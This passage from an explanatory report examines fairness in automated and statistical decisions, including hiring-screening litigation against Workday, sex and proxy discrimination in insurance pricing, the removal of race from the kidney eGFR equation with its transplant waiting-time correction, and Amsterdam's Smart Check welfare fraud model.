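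One private case has got past that obstacle for now. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage applications. He received no offers and sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions and that it is not an employer.

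In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination against Workday but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. The judge reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the task of rejecting some candidates. In May 2025 the same judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. These preliminary rulings did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates.

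The agency theory would make any vendor that designs a test answerable for its results alongside the employer. A promise to meet the four-fifths ratio would give a vendor little protection against the age claim. Neither the Guidelines nor New York's audits cover age, so a vendor could pass every check they prescribe without comparing older and younger applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel also left age out of its opinion, because age distinctions face less strict constitutional review than racial ones. But employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

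## Insurance pricing and the actuarial idea of fairness

An American employer that scores men and women differently on a hiring test breaks Title VII, but life insurers in most of the United States openly charge women less than men of the same age because women tend to live longer. Actuaries, who estimate what insurance claims will cost, regard this difference as fair. Equality law sometimes allows such differences and sometimes forbids insurers to use a characteristic, however well it predicts cost.

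### A premium that matches expected cost

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes actuarial fairness as the traditional benchmark for insurance prices. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the customer's expected losses. If one driver in ten has an accident each year and the average accident costs 5,000, the fair premium is 500 before expenses and profit. According to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025), the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American body for car and property insurance actuaries, similarly considers a rate "not unfairly discriminatory" if it is a sound estimate of the future costs of an individual risk. Under this principle, a price difference is unfair discrimination if costs do not explain it.

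The main professional rule in the United States is the Actuarial Standards Board's Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 12, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005). It applies to actuaries who design, review or change a system for sorting customers into risk classes. Under the standard, rates are "equitable" if the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost. The standard notes that people often say "fair" instead. The board deliberately limited both words to rates, so the standard does not set out a wider theory of fairness.

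Under the standard, an actuary should choose characteristics that correlate with cost but does not have to show that they cause it. The characteristics should also be objective, so "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" is acceptable but "blindness" is not. Actuaries must comply with the law when they set up risk classes, and they should disclose any significant effect they know the law has on the results. The standard therefore never requires an actuary to use a characteristic that the law forbids, but the resulting lawful prices may not meet its definition of equitable.

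Actuarial fairness also depends on how finely the insurer sorts its customers. Suppose male drivers cost 600 a year on average, but 80% of them cost 450 and the other 20% cost 1,200. If the insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, 600 is the fair premium for the class, although the 80% pay a third more than they cost. Better data would let the insurer split the class. The standard calls for classes that are reasonably uniform but large enough to support reliable statistics, and leaves the actuary to judge how to balance the two.

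### A slow revision

The 2005 standard has no section on protected characteristics. In September 2023 the board approved a draft revision, also called *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, that adds one. The new section says actuaries must follow the law on prohibited outcomes for protected classes. It also says they should understand how the law defines protected classes, treats unintended bias and addresses methods for estimating a system's effect on those classes.

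Under a separate section of the draft, actuaries should "consider the potential for unintended bias" to the extent appropriate for their assignment. The draft defines unintended bias as any effect on particular customers that the system's designers did not intend, which could include a higher premium for owners of red cars. This definition is too broad for an actuary to know what to look for, and actuaries only have to consider the bias. The psychologists' *Standards* set a stronger duty when a test produces a gap between groups.

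The draft does tighten one requirement, by requiring actuaries to have a rational explanation for the link between a characteristic and the risk, so that the link is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". If a model showed that people who apply for cover at 3 a.m. have more accidents, the correlation alone would no longer be enough. The draft also drops the sentence that equates fair rates with cost-based ones.

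Brian Mullen, chair of the task force revising the standard, called unintended bias "an emerging issue" in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Proposed Revisions to ASOP No. 12* (2024) and noted that the 2005 text never uses the word "model". The task force was still at work in 2025, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The board's website listed the draft as ongoing in June 2026, so actuaries who price with machine learning still follow the 2005 standard.

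### One premium for men and women

Suppose a car insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, with expected yearly claims of 600 for each man and 400 for each woman. If it charges everyone 500, it breaks even, but each woman pays 100 more than her expected claims, which subsidises the men, who each pay 100 less than theirs.

Women may respond by leaving. If half of them do, the insurer has two men for every woman, and its break-even premium rises to (2 × 600 + 400)/3, or about 533. More women may then leave, and if they all go, the premium reaches 600. Actuaries call this problem adverse selection. The 2005 standard's appendix describes nineteenth-century societies that sold life insurance without regard to age and failed. Risk varies much more with age than with sex, however, so their failure is weak evidence about the effects of pooling men and women.

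Departures can also stop early, because most people will pay more than their expected claims to avoid risk. Suppose the most that women would pay for cover is spread evenly between 450 and 650, and that all the men stay. At a premium of 500, a quarter of the women leave. A few more leave as the premium rises, and the premium settles at about 522 with 64% of the women still insured. If every woman would pay at least 500, none would leave.

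Adverse selection matters most when insurance is voluntary and people who cost less to insure than the premium do not value it much. It also matters when a competing insurer can offer these people a price based on their own cost. Compulsory insurance removes the first problem, and a ban on such pricing that applies to every insurer removes much of the second. For example, if all drivers must have liability insurance and no insurer may price by sex, a woman cannot avoid the pooled premium unless she stops driving.

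An individual insurer can still lose money under such rules. If 70% of its customers are men, its claims average 540 per customer, so at a premium of 500 it loses 40 on each. Some countries with compulsory health insurance, including the Netherlands, compensate insurers whose customers cost more. But even when insurance is compulsory, each woman still pays 100 more than she is expected to cost, and someone has to decide whether that transfer is fair.

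### The *Test-Achats* case

European law decided that question for sex in 2011. A 2004 directive had required equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that under Article 5(1), the directive's main rule for insurers, the use of sex as an actuarial factor must not lead to different premiums or benefits in contracts made after December 21, 2007.

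According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* (2011), Article 5(2) let a country allow insurers to keep such differences if it decided to do so before that date and if "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The directive thus made the equality lawyers' idea of fairness the rule and the actuaries' idea an exception.

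Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. In June 2008, the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law. A year later, that court referred the case, *Test-Achats*, to the European Court of Justice (Tobler, 2012). The Council of the EU, which had adopted the directive, defended the exemption on actuarial grounds, doubting that men and women were in comparable situations if they presented different risks.

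The European Court of Justice rejected this argument on March 1, 2011. In its *Judgment of the Court*, it reasoned that the directive already treated men and women as comparable, because the directive's purpose was to apply unisex rules to premiums and benefits. The exemption had no end date, so countries could have kept it forever and defeated that purpose. The court held that the exemption was incompatible with the ban on sex discrimination and the guarantee of equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and declared it invalid from December 21, 2012.

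Accurate statistics were no defence once the legislature had chosen unisex premiums, and the judges did not find the insurers' statistics wrong. The ruling is narrower than it may appear, because it depends on a contradiction within one directive and does not affect pricing by age. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had criticised the actuarial idea more directly, arguing that insurers used sex as a convenient substitute for habits and circumstances that affect risk more closely. The earlier example of four in five men overpaying supports that argument, although insurers could reply that they often cannot observe those habits.

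From December 21, 2012, the unisex rule applied to new contracts "without any possible exception", as the European Commission put it. Existing contracts could continue. Under the rule, young women lost an advantage in car insurance, but women buying annuities gained because insurers could no longer pay them less each year for their longer life expectancy.

### Proxies after the ban

Insurers could still use other characteristics. The Commission's guidelines allow a factor that correlates with sex if it affects risk in its own right. They give the example of engine size, which insurers may use even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. The economist Stephen McDonald compared British car insurance quotes from before and after the switch. Among younger drivers, quotes for people in mostly male occupations rose relative to quotes for people in mostly female ones. This suggests that occupation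 had become a partial proxy for sex, but it does not show that insurers intended it.

A model can produce such a change without anyone planning it. Suppose a large engine adds 100 to any driver's expected claims, and 70% of men and 30% of women have one. Expected claims are 630 for men with large engines and 530 for men with small ones, and 470 and 370 for women, so the averages are still 600 for men and 400 for women. An insurer that removes sex from its data and prices by engine size charges each driver the average for their engine class, which is 582 for large engines (0.7 × 630 + 0.3 × 470) and 418 for small ones. The difference is 164, though a large engine adds only 100 to anyone's claims. The other 64 arises because men have higher expected claims and are more likely to have large engines.

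The "discrimination-free premium", which Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes that part. The two calculations differ only in their weights:

Unadjusted premium = sum over sexes of (share of that sex in the engine class × its cost in the class)

Discrimination-free premium = sum over sexes of (share of that sex among all customers × its cost in the class)

Half of all customers are men, so the second formula gives 550 for a large engine (0.5 × 630 + 0.5 × 470) and 450 for a small one. The difference is now 100, the effect of the engine alone.

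| Pricing method | Large engine, man / woman | Small engine, man / woman | Average man / woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and engine size | 630 / 470 | 530 / 370 | 600 / 400 |
| Engine size, unadjusted | 582 / 582 | 418 / 418 | 533 / 467 |
| Engine size, discrimination-free | 550 / 550 | 450 / 450 | 520 / 480 |
| One premium | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |

Under the discrimination-free premium, men still pay 40 more than women on average because more of them have vehicles with large engines. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) notes that actuarial researchers now distinguish proxy discrimination from group fairness, which compares outcomes between groups. The discrimination-free premium addresses only proxy discrimination. Calculating it also requires data on sex, so an insurer that deletes this data to comply with the ban cannot calculate the premium.

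### Colorado's insurance law

American states generally let insurers base prices on cost but forbid them from using certain inputs. Texas, for example, bars insurers from charging people different rates because of race, colour, religion or national origin. Colorado went further in 2021 with Senate Bill 21-169, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices*, which deals with results as well as inputs. It covers marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims, and is separate from the state's general law on AI decisions.

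The law is aimed particularly at external consumer data, meaning information that insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting, such as credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership, education and court records. Using such data, or a model built on it, is unfair discrimination if the data correlates with a protected characteristic, the use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

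The third condition makes actuarial fairness part of a law about unequal results. Suppose a credit score raises the average premium of Black customers by 12%. If their claims are also 12% higher, the insurer has a good defence. If their claims are only 5% higher, the remaining difference is hard to justify. The law sets no figure for what is "reasonable". European insurers have had no such defence for pricing by sex since *Test-Achats*.

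The law's protected characteristics include race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender identity, but the rules that implement it are narrower. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use external data to have a system for determining whether that data may result in unfair discrimination "with respect to race". The board or a board committee must oversee this system. The insurer must also keep an inventory of its data and models, monitor them for drift and give customers enough information to act on an adverse decision. It remains responsible even if it buys a model from a vendor.

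The regulation applied only to individual life insurance when it took effect in November 2023. Since October 15, 2025, it has also covered private car insurance and health benefit plans, but not home insurance. Life insurers report each year on December 1, and car and health insurers had to submit their first full reports on July 1, 2026. An officer must attest that the company complies, or the company must submit a plan to fix the problem.

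Customers can make little use of these reports in a dispute, because the law treats the reports as trade secrets, keeps them confidential and makes them inadmissible in private lawsuits. The commissioner can still publish aggregated data.

### What insurers would have to test

The regulation requires insurers to run the quantitative tests that the division prescribes, but the division has not yet prescribed any. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, which summarises the division's bulletin of June 10, 2026, insurers in all three lines need not describe such tests in their reports until the division adopts testing rules. They must still look for racial discrimination, using methods they choose.

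The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have life insurers estimate their customers' race, because the law does not require them to ask for it. They would use a version of the lenders' surname-and-address method that also uses first names. Insurers would then compare Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white ones, after allowing for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. An EU version of the rule could not treat gender as an acceptable explanation for a price difference.

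Under the draft, an insurer comparing approval rates first checks whether a difference is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05, and if so, whether it is at least five percentage points. A significant gap between approval rates of 90% and 84% would lead to further tests, though the ratio of 0.93 passes the four-fifths rule used in hiring, while a gap between 20% and 15.5% would not, though its ratio is below 0.8. Because life insurers approve most applicants, the draft would usually be stricter than the four-fifths rule. For premiums, the threshold is 5% above the average rate per $1,000 of cover.

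An insurer that exceeds a threshold must find the variables responsible. It models its decisions or premiums twice, once with all its ordinary variables and once with estimated race added. If the coefficient of any external variable changes between the two models, that variable counts as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer must act.

This last test is badly designed. It sets no tolerance, although coefficients nearly always move a little when an analyst adds a correlated variable. It can also miss an obvious proxy. If an insurer's premium is a simple sum of its inputs, the first model reproduces the premium exactly, so adding race changes nothing and every variable passes. The test also uses no data on deaths or claims, so it cannot show whether a difference exceeds what losses would justify, which is the legal question.

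### Objections and the regulator's response

The American Academy of Actuaries objected to the draft's use of p-values, which depend heavily on sample size. With 7,500 applicants in each of two groups, a difference between approval rates of 90% and 89% would be statistically significant, but with 200 in each, a difference between 90% and 85% would not. The draft's five-point threshold partly addresses the large-sample problem, because a one-point difference would not reach it. Nothing in the draft addresses the small-sample problem, so a small insurer could stop testing despite a difference that would matter to its customers.

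Insurers objected to the whole approach. Brian Bayerle of their trade association, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), called it "extremely prescriptive" in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. He said that the required detail looked unworkable, would discourage innovation and would bring consumers no clear benefit. The ACLI has an obvious interest in lighter rules, and requiring insurers to keep an inventory of their own models seems workable, but the complaint is more convincing when applied to the variable test.

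ACLI then wrote its own draft testing rule. The academy commented on it in July 2024 and again in September, after the division had met with ACLI about it. In both letters, the academy supported Colorado's aim of preventing unfair discrimination but disputed the method.

The division has responded mostly by postponing the tests. In October 2024 it first waived the requirement that life insurers describe them. It did go ahead with the governance rules, extending them to car and health insurers in 2025, as Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* (2025) reports. Delaying the tests was better than adopting the flawed 2023 draft unchanged, but insurers still had no official test nearly five years after the law passed.

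### What an insurer's own policy must decide

Colorado's regulation also requires each insurer to document the principles, values and objectives that guide its use of external data. A company could fill this document with general statements about fairness, but its pricing team will eventually need a more specific definition. Suppose a credit score predicts claims accurately and raises premiums more for Black customers than for white customers, but only by as much as their losses justify. Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination would not stop the insurer from using the score. The insurer would have to decide whether to keep it, in line with actuarial fairness, or drop it to narrow the gap between groups.

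ASOP No. 12 does not forbid the second choice. Under the standard, actuaries should consider limits arising from a company's business practices and disclose their significant effects. A pricing policy can also fall between the two choices. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) treats fairness as a continuum between actuarial pricing and solidarity, the idea that customers should share costs, and its method controls how widely premiums vary within a risk class. In the simplest compromise, an insurer would charge each customer the midpoint between their own expected cost and the average. In the example, men would pay 550 and women 450, if the law allowed the insurer to price by sex.

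An insurer that adopts actuarial fairness has to apply it even when doing so reduces profit. Some companies have used price optimisation, which charges more to customers who are less likely to shop around. Two people with the same expected claims then pay different premiums, which is unfair by the actuarial definition. Maryland banned the practice in property and casualty insurance in 2014. Where it is still lawful, an insurer that charges loyal customers extra cannot consistently defend its use of credit scores on the grounds that they reflect cost.

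Competition limits how far a company can move in the other direction alone. Suppose one insurer adopts the discrimination-free premiums of 550 and 450 while its rivals charge 582 and 418 for the same cover. Drivers with small engines can save 32 by moving to a rival, and drivers with large engines can save 32 by switching to this insurer. The new customers cost an average of 582 each to insure but pay 550, so the insurer loses an average of 32 on each. If the law required every insurer to use the discrimination-free method, drivers could not save money by switching, and the insurer could keep its premiums.

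## Race in the equation for kidney function

American kidney specialists removed race from their standard equation on their own initiative, whereas European insurers stopped pricing by sex because a court ruling required them to. The US federal government adopted a rule on such tools only after the specialists had acted. The equation is far simpler than most AI models, but laboratory software applies it automatically to routine blood tests, and doctors act on the results.

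Doctors usually express kidney function as the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid in millilitres that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly means infusing a chemical into the blood and tracking how fast the patient clears it. Laboratories normally estimate it from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The estimate, or eGFR, is above 90 in a healthy adult younger than 60 years. An eGFR below 60 for more than three months indicates chronic kidney disease. Doctors also use the eGFR to set drug doses, judge whether a patient can safely have certain scans and decide when to refer someone to a specialist.

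The use of race in the equation matters most for transplants. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the American waiting list. A transplant programme may register a patient at any estimated filtration rate, but the patient earns waiting time only once the rate is 20 or below, or once dialysis begins (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*). Patients who have waited longer generally get an offer sooner.

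### From 18 to 20.9

In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation that multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is as follows, where ^ means "to the power of":

2009 eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.68 has an eGFR of 18.0 without the multiplier and 20.9 with it. If two such men register on the same day, one white and one Black, only the white man starts accruing waiting time.

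The Black patient's delay depends on how fast his kidneys deteriorate. Without the multiplier, his value would have been 20 when it was reported as 23.2. If the reported value falls by 3 a year, he loses about a year of waiting time because of the multiplier.

### Why the multiplier was there

Delgado, Baweja and colleagues recount in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* that researchers in the 1990s found higher creatinine levels in Black adults than in white adults with the same measured GFR. An equation published in 1999, known as MDRD after the study behind it, therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by about 1.2. CKD-EPI found a similar difference when it pooled ten studies. Many specialists saw the change as progress because an earlier formula had relied on data from 249 white men.

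An estimate that is too low can also harm a patient. A doctor may diagnose a disease that the patient does not have, or withhold a drug that is unsafe only for people with weak kidneys. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues that the race-based equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. This argument resembles the testing profession's case for calibration.

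Critics replied that nobody knew what the race term stood for. Researchers had suggested explanations such as muscle mass but had not confirmed any. The category "Black" also groups people of very different ancestry, and it is unclear whether it applies to a patient with one Black parent. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, staff in the study behind the 1999 equation assigned participants' ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by skin colour. Only 12% of the participants were Black.

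The multiplier always made a Black patient's kidneys look healthier, and the critics also argued that this could postpone diagnosis, referral and transplant in a group that develops kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of white Americans. The evidence for this argument was weaker than its popularity suggests. Delgado and colleagues noted that Black patients were already reaching specialists late before laboratories widely reported eGFR, and that no study had conclusively traced the disparities to the equation. For transplant waiting time, however, the delay follows directly from the multiplication.

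CKD-EPI later checked the 2009 equation against measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 3.7. Without the multiplier, it underestimated their function by a median of 7.1. By a rough calculation, a multiplier of about 1.11 would have given both groups the same median error. So the critics were right that 1.159 was too high, and the defenders were right that the multiplier corrected for a real average difference.

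### The task force and the refitted equation

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the kidney specialists' professional body, announced a joint task force on the use of race in estimating GFR. Its members included patients as well as doctors, laboratory experts and a pharmacist. The task force identified 26 ways of estimating GFR and narrowed them to five. Neil Powe, one of its two chairs, told the laboratory magazine *CAP Today* that change was necessary but that "we needed a pathway to replacement."

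In September 2021 the task force recommended that every American laboratory immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI equation. The researchers had gone back to the 8,254 people whose data produced the 2009 equation and fitted it again without a race term. For the same men as before:

2021 eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The 50-year-old now has an eGFR of 19.2 whatever his race, so he earns waiting time. The table compares the equations in CKD-EPI's test. "Correct stage" is the share of people whose estimated and directly measured kidney function fell in the same range.

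| Equation | Median error, Black / other | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black / other | Correct stage, Black / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high / 0.5 too high | 85% / 90% | 63% / 69% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low / 0.5 too high | 86% / 90% | 59% / 69% |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low / 3.9 too high | 87% / 87% | 62% / 67% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low / 2.9 too high | 91% / 91% | 68% / 70% |

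The 2021 creatinine equation is about as inaccurate for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction. It is also less accurate for everyone else, and the difference between the two groups' median errors grows from 3.2 to about 7.5. Removing race therefore made the equation less fair as measured by calibration, but it brought the equation closer to error-rate parity, because large errors are now equally common in both groups.

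The make-up of the research data also affects how much error each group has. Black people were 31.5% of the participants, so the refitted equation is a compromise weighted towards the non-Black majority. When the researchers varied that share, the error in each group changed but the difference between the groups did not, and no equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex can remove it.

Williams objects that the new equation will remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black. CKD-EPI estimated a net fall of about 3.2 million, along with a rise of about 600,000 among Black adults. Some people who lose the diagnosis never had the disease, but others do have it, and the new equation overestimates their kidney function by more than the old one did. The task force judged the errors small enough for most clinical decisions. That is defensible for a first blood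 test, but a doctor should not rely on the estimate alone when the patient is close to a threshold.

The task force therefore also called for much wider use of cystatin C, a protein whose blood level rises as the kidneys fail, especially to confirm a first result. An equation that combines it with creatinine needs no race term and is more accurate for Black patients than any creatinine equation, including the one with the multiplier. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that equations using both substances overestimated GFR by an average of 1.8 in Black and non-Black participants alike. It included only five comparisons, and the figure for Black participants is imprecise. Still, a second blood test eases the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment in a way that adjusting the coefficients could not. The main obstacle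 is that fewer laboratories offer the cystatin C test quickly and cheaply.

### Hospitals ahead of the guideline and behind it

Hospitals and laboratories had departed from professional guidance before the task force reported. An international guideline recommended the 2009 equation or one of similar accuracy, but American laboratories still used the 1999 equation most often, according to Delgado and colleagues. The 1999 equation's multiplier raised a Black patient's result by 21.2% (*Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*), so an unadjusted result of 18 became 21.8.

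Other institutions dropped the multiplier ahead of the guideline and calculated Black patients' eGFR the same way as everyone else's. They put equal treatment above the professional norm of accuracy before anyone had properly tested the result against measured GFR. This approach, shown in the second row of the table, has the largest error for Black patients. It also meant that the same patient could have an eGFR of 18 at one hospital and 20.9 at another.

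The task force wanted a single national equation partly to end such differences, but it had no power to make laboratories adopt one. Some professional bodies elsewhere have not followed it either. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation without the value for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. This keeps the estimate accurate for most Europeans, but if the American figures apply, it gives Black Europeans the least accurate of the four options. The federation also recommends more use of cystatin C, which would help Black Europeans.

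### Giving back waiting time

Unlike the task force, the transplant network could bar transplant programmes from using any equation with a race term for the waiting list, and it did so from July 27, 2022. The final rule allowed any race-free equation, as OPTN (2022) had proposed. The ban helped future patients, but those already on the list kept their late starting dates. On December 5 the board unanimously approved a way to correct those dates, and it took effect a month later (OPTN, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*).

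Programmes had to check every Black candidate on their lists and apply to backdate the waiting time of those the old equation had delayed. The committees that developed the plan had first made this voluntary because they expected large programmes to object to the work. Poff reports that the public response overwhelmingly favoured a requirement, so that a patient's correction would not depend on their hospital. UNOS, which ran the network, gave programmes until January 3, 2024 (*Implementation notice*, 2023). Programmes also had to notify all their candidates before and after the review.

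A candidate qualifies only if removing race moves an old result from above 20 to 20 or below. In Poff's examples, a patient who goes from 22 to 19 qualifies, but one who goes from 14 to 11 does not, because 14 was already below the threshold. The network accepted two methods of removing race, so two programmes could treat the same patient differently. For a 50-year-old man with a reported value of 22, dropping the race multiplier from the 2009 equation gives 19.0, which qualifies, while the 2021 equation gives 20.2, which does not.

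Committee members disagreed about patients who had first earned waiting time by starting dialysis. Some wanted to exclude them, arguing that doctors refer patients of every race too late. The correction can credit time before a patient registered, but the ordinary rule for eGFR cannot, so a white patient whose eGFR fell to 19 two years before registering gets no credit for those years. Those who wanted to include dialysis patients answered that an inflated result could have caused the late referral. The committees included these patients but required that removing the multiplier move the old result across the threshold of 20. This requirement ties the correction to the multiplier, though it cannot prove that a particular patient would otherwise have registered earlier.

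By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time each, or 51,061 years in total. These figures come from a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises. The study compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, and with no significant change among other candidates. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the transplant system could have contributed. But a rise in transplants among Black candidates when they gained priority is what one would expect if the correction worked.

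Many Black candidates received no correction to their waiting time. Researchers at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received one in the first year. Some of the other candidates had never lost time, but some had lost it and could not prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre received a correction. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died.

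Some patients have sued. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, Welch alleged that the multiplier had kept him off the waiting list when he first qualified. By then the network had restored 2,417 days (more than six and a half years) of his waiting time. He relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Midpage's *Welch v. United Network* reports that the court ruled for UNOS on this claim because it did not receive federal financial assistance in the legal sense. But in February 2026 a judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's Title VI claim against UNOS proceed, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. The same month, a judge in Los Angeles was considering whether a similar suit could proceed as a class action, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring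 suit* (2026).

### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as most hospitals do. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed new regulations under it in August 2022, almost a year after the task force's recommendation. The final version, published in the Federal Register (2024) on May 6, includes section 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools". Racial discrimination in federally funded care had been illegal for decades, but the kidney profession changed its equation before this rule on tools existed.

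The rule defines a tool broadly. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* points out that the definition covers paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients as well as software. The definition also covers tools that assess a patient's health, determine eligibility for care or recommend treatment. The rule would therefore apply to the eGFR equation and to an AI model that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight.

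Section 92.210 bans discrimination through the use of such tools. It also requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic. For each of these, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. With a purchased AI model, it would have to ask the vendor for a list of inputs. If race is among them, the hospital could compare the model's errors across groups, tell clinicians when to disregard the output, or choose another product.

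The rule does not ban race as an input, and a hospital that removes race still has duties under it. The 2021 kidney equation still uses age and sex, so a hospital has to identify it too, although the published accuracy figures should make it easy to defend. A greater weakness is that hospitals have to search only for inputs that measure a protected characteristic. A model that uses postal codes or past medical spending may disadvantage Black patients without appearing on the hospital's list. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital might not discover the problem until a patient complained.

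Hospitals had to comply with these duties by May 1, 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published on June 2, confirms that the other provisions "remain in force". Section 92.210 therefore appears to have still been binding in late 2026. It is less certain whether HHS will enforce it. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that the department's intentions had become less clear because its priorities had changed, it was reorganising and several of its online compliance guides had disappeared.

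Meanwhile, a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from using race in their clinical tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

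## Amsterdam's test of a welfare fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. The city tried to settle what fairness required before the model affected anyone. It chose a fairness measure and adjusted the model when the first version failed to meet it. The city tried the new version on live applications in 2023 and abandoned the project that November.

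The city also let reporters examine its code and several versions of the model. Their investigation, which involved MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods. Because privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, its staff ran the reporters' tests and returned totals. The staff could not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier data, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

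### After the childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a self-learning model to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that when the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

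Amsterdam had previously used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Officials still wanted a model because they were unhappy with the existing process. Caseworkers review every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the reporters that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

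The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

### How Smart Check worked

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs and labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if the score exceeded 0.56. The inputs covered the applicant's address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

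The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postal codes. But they trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could still learn caseworkers' prejudices through the remaining inputs. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation.

### The city's fairness rule

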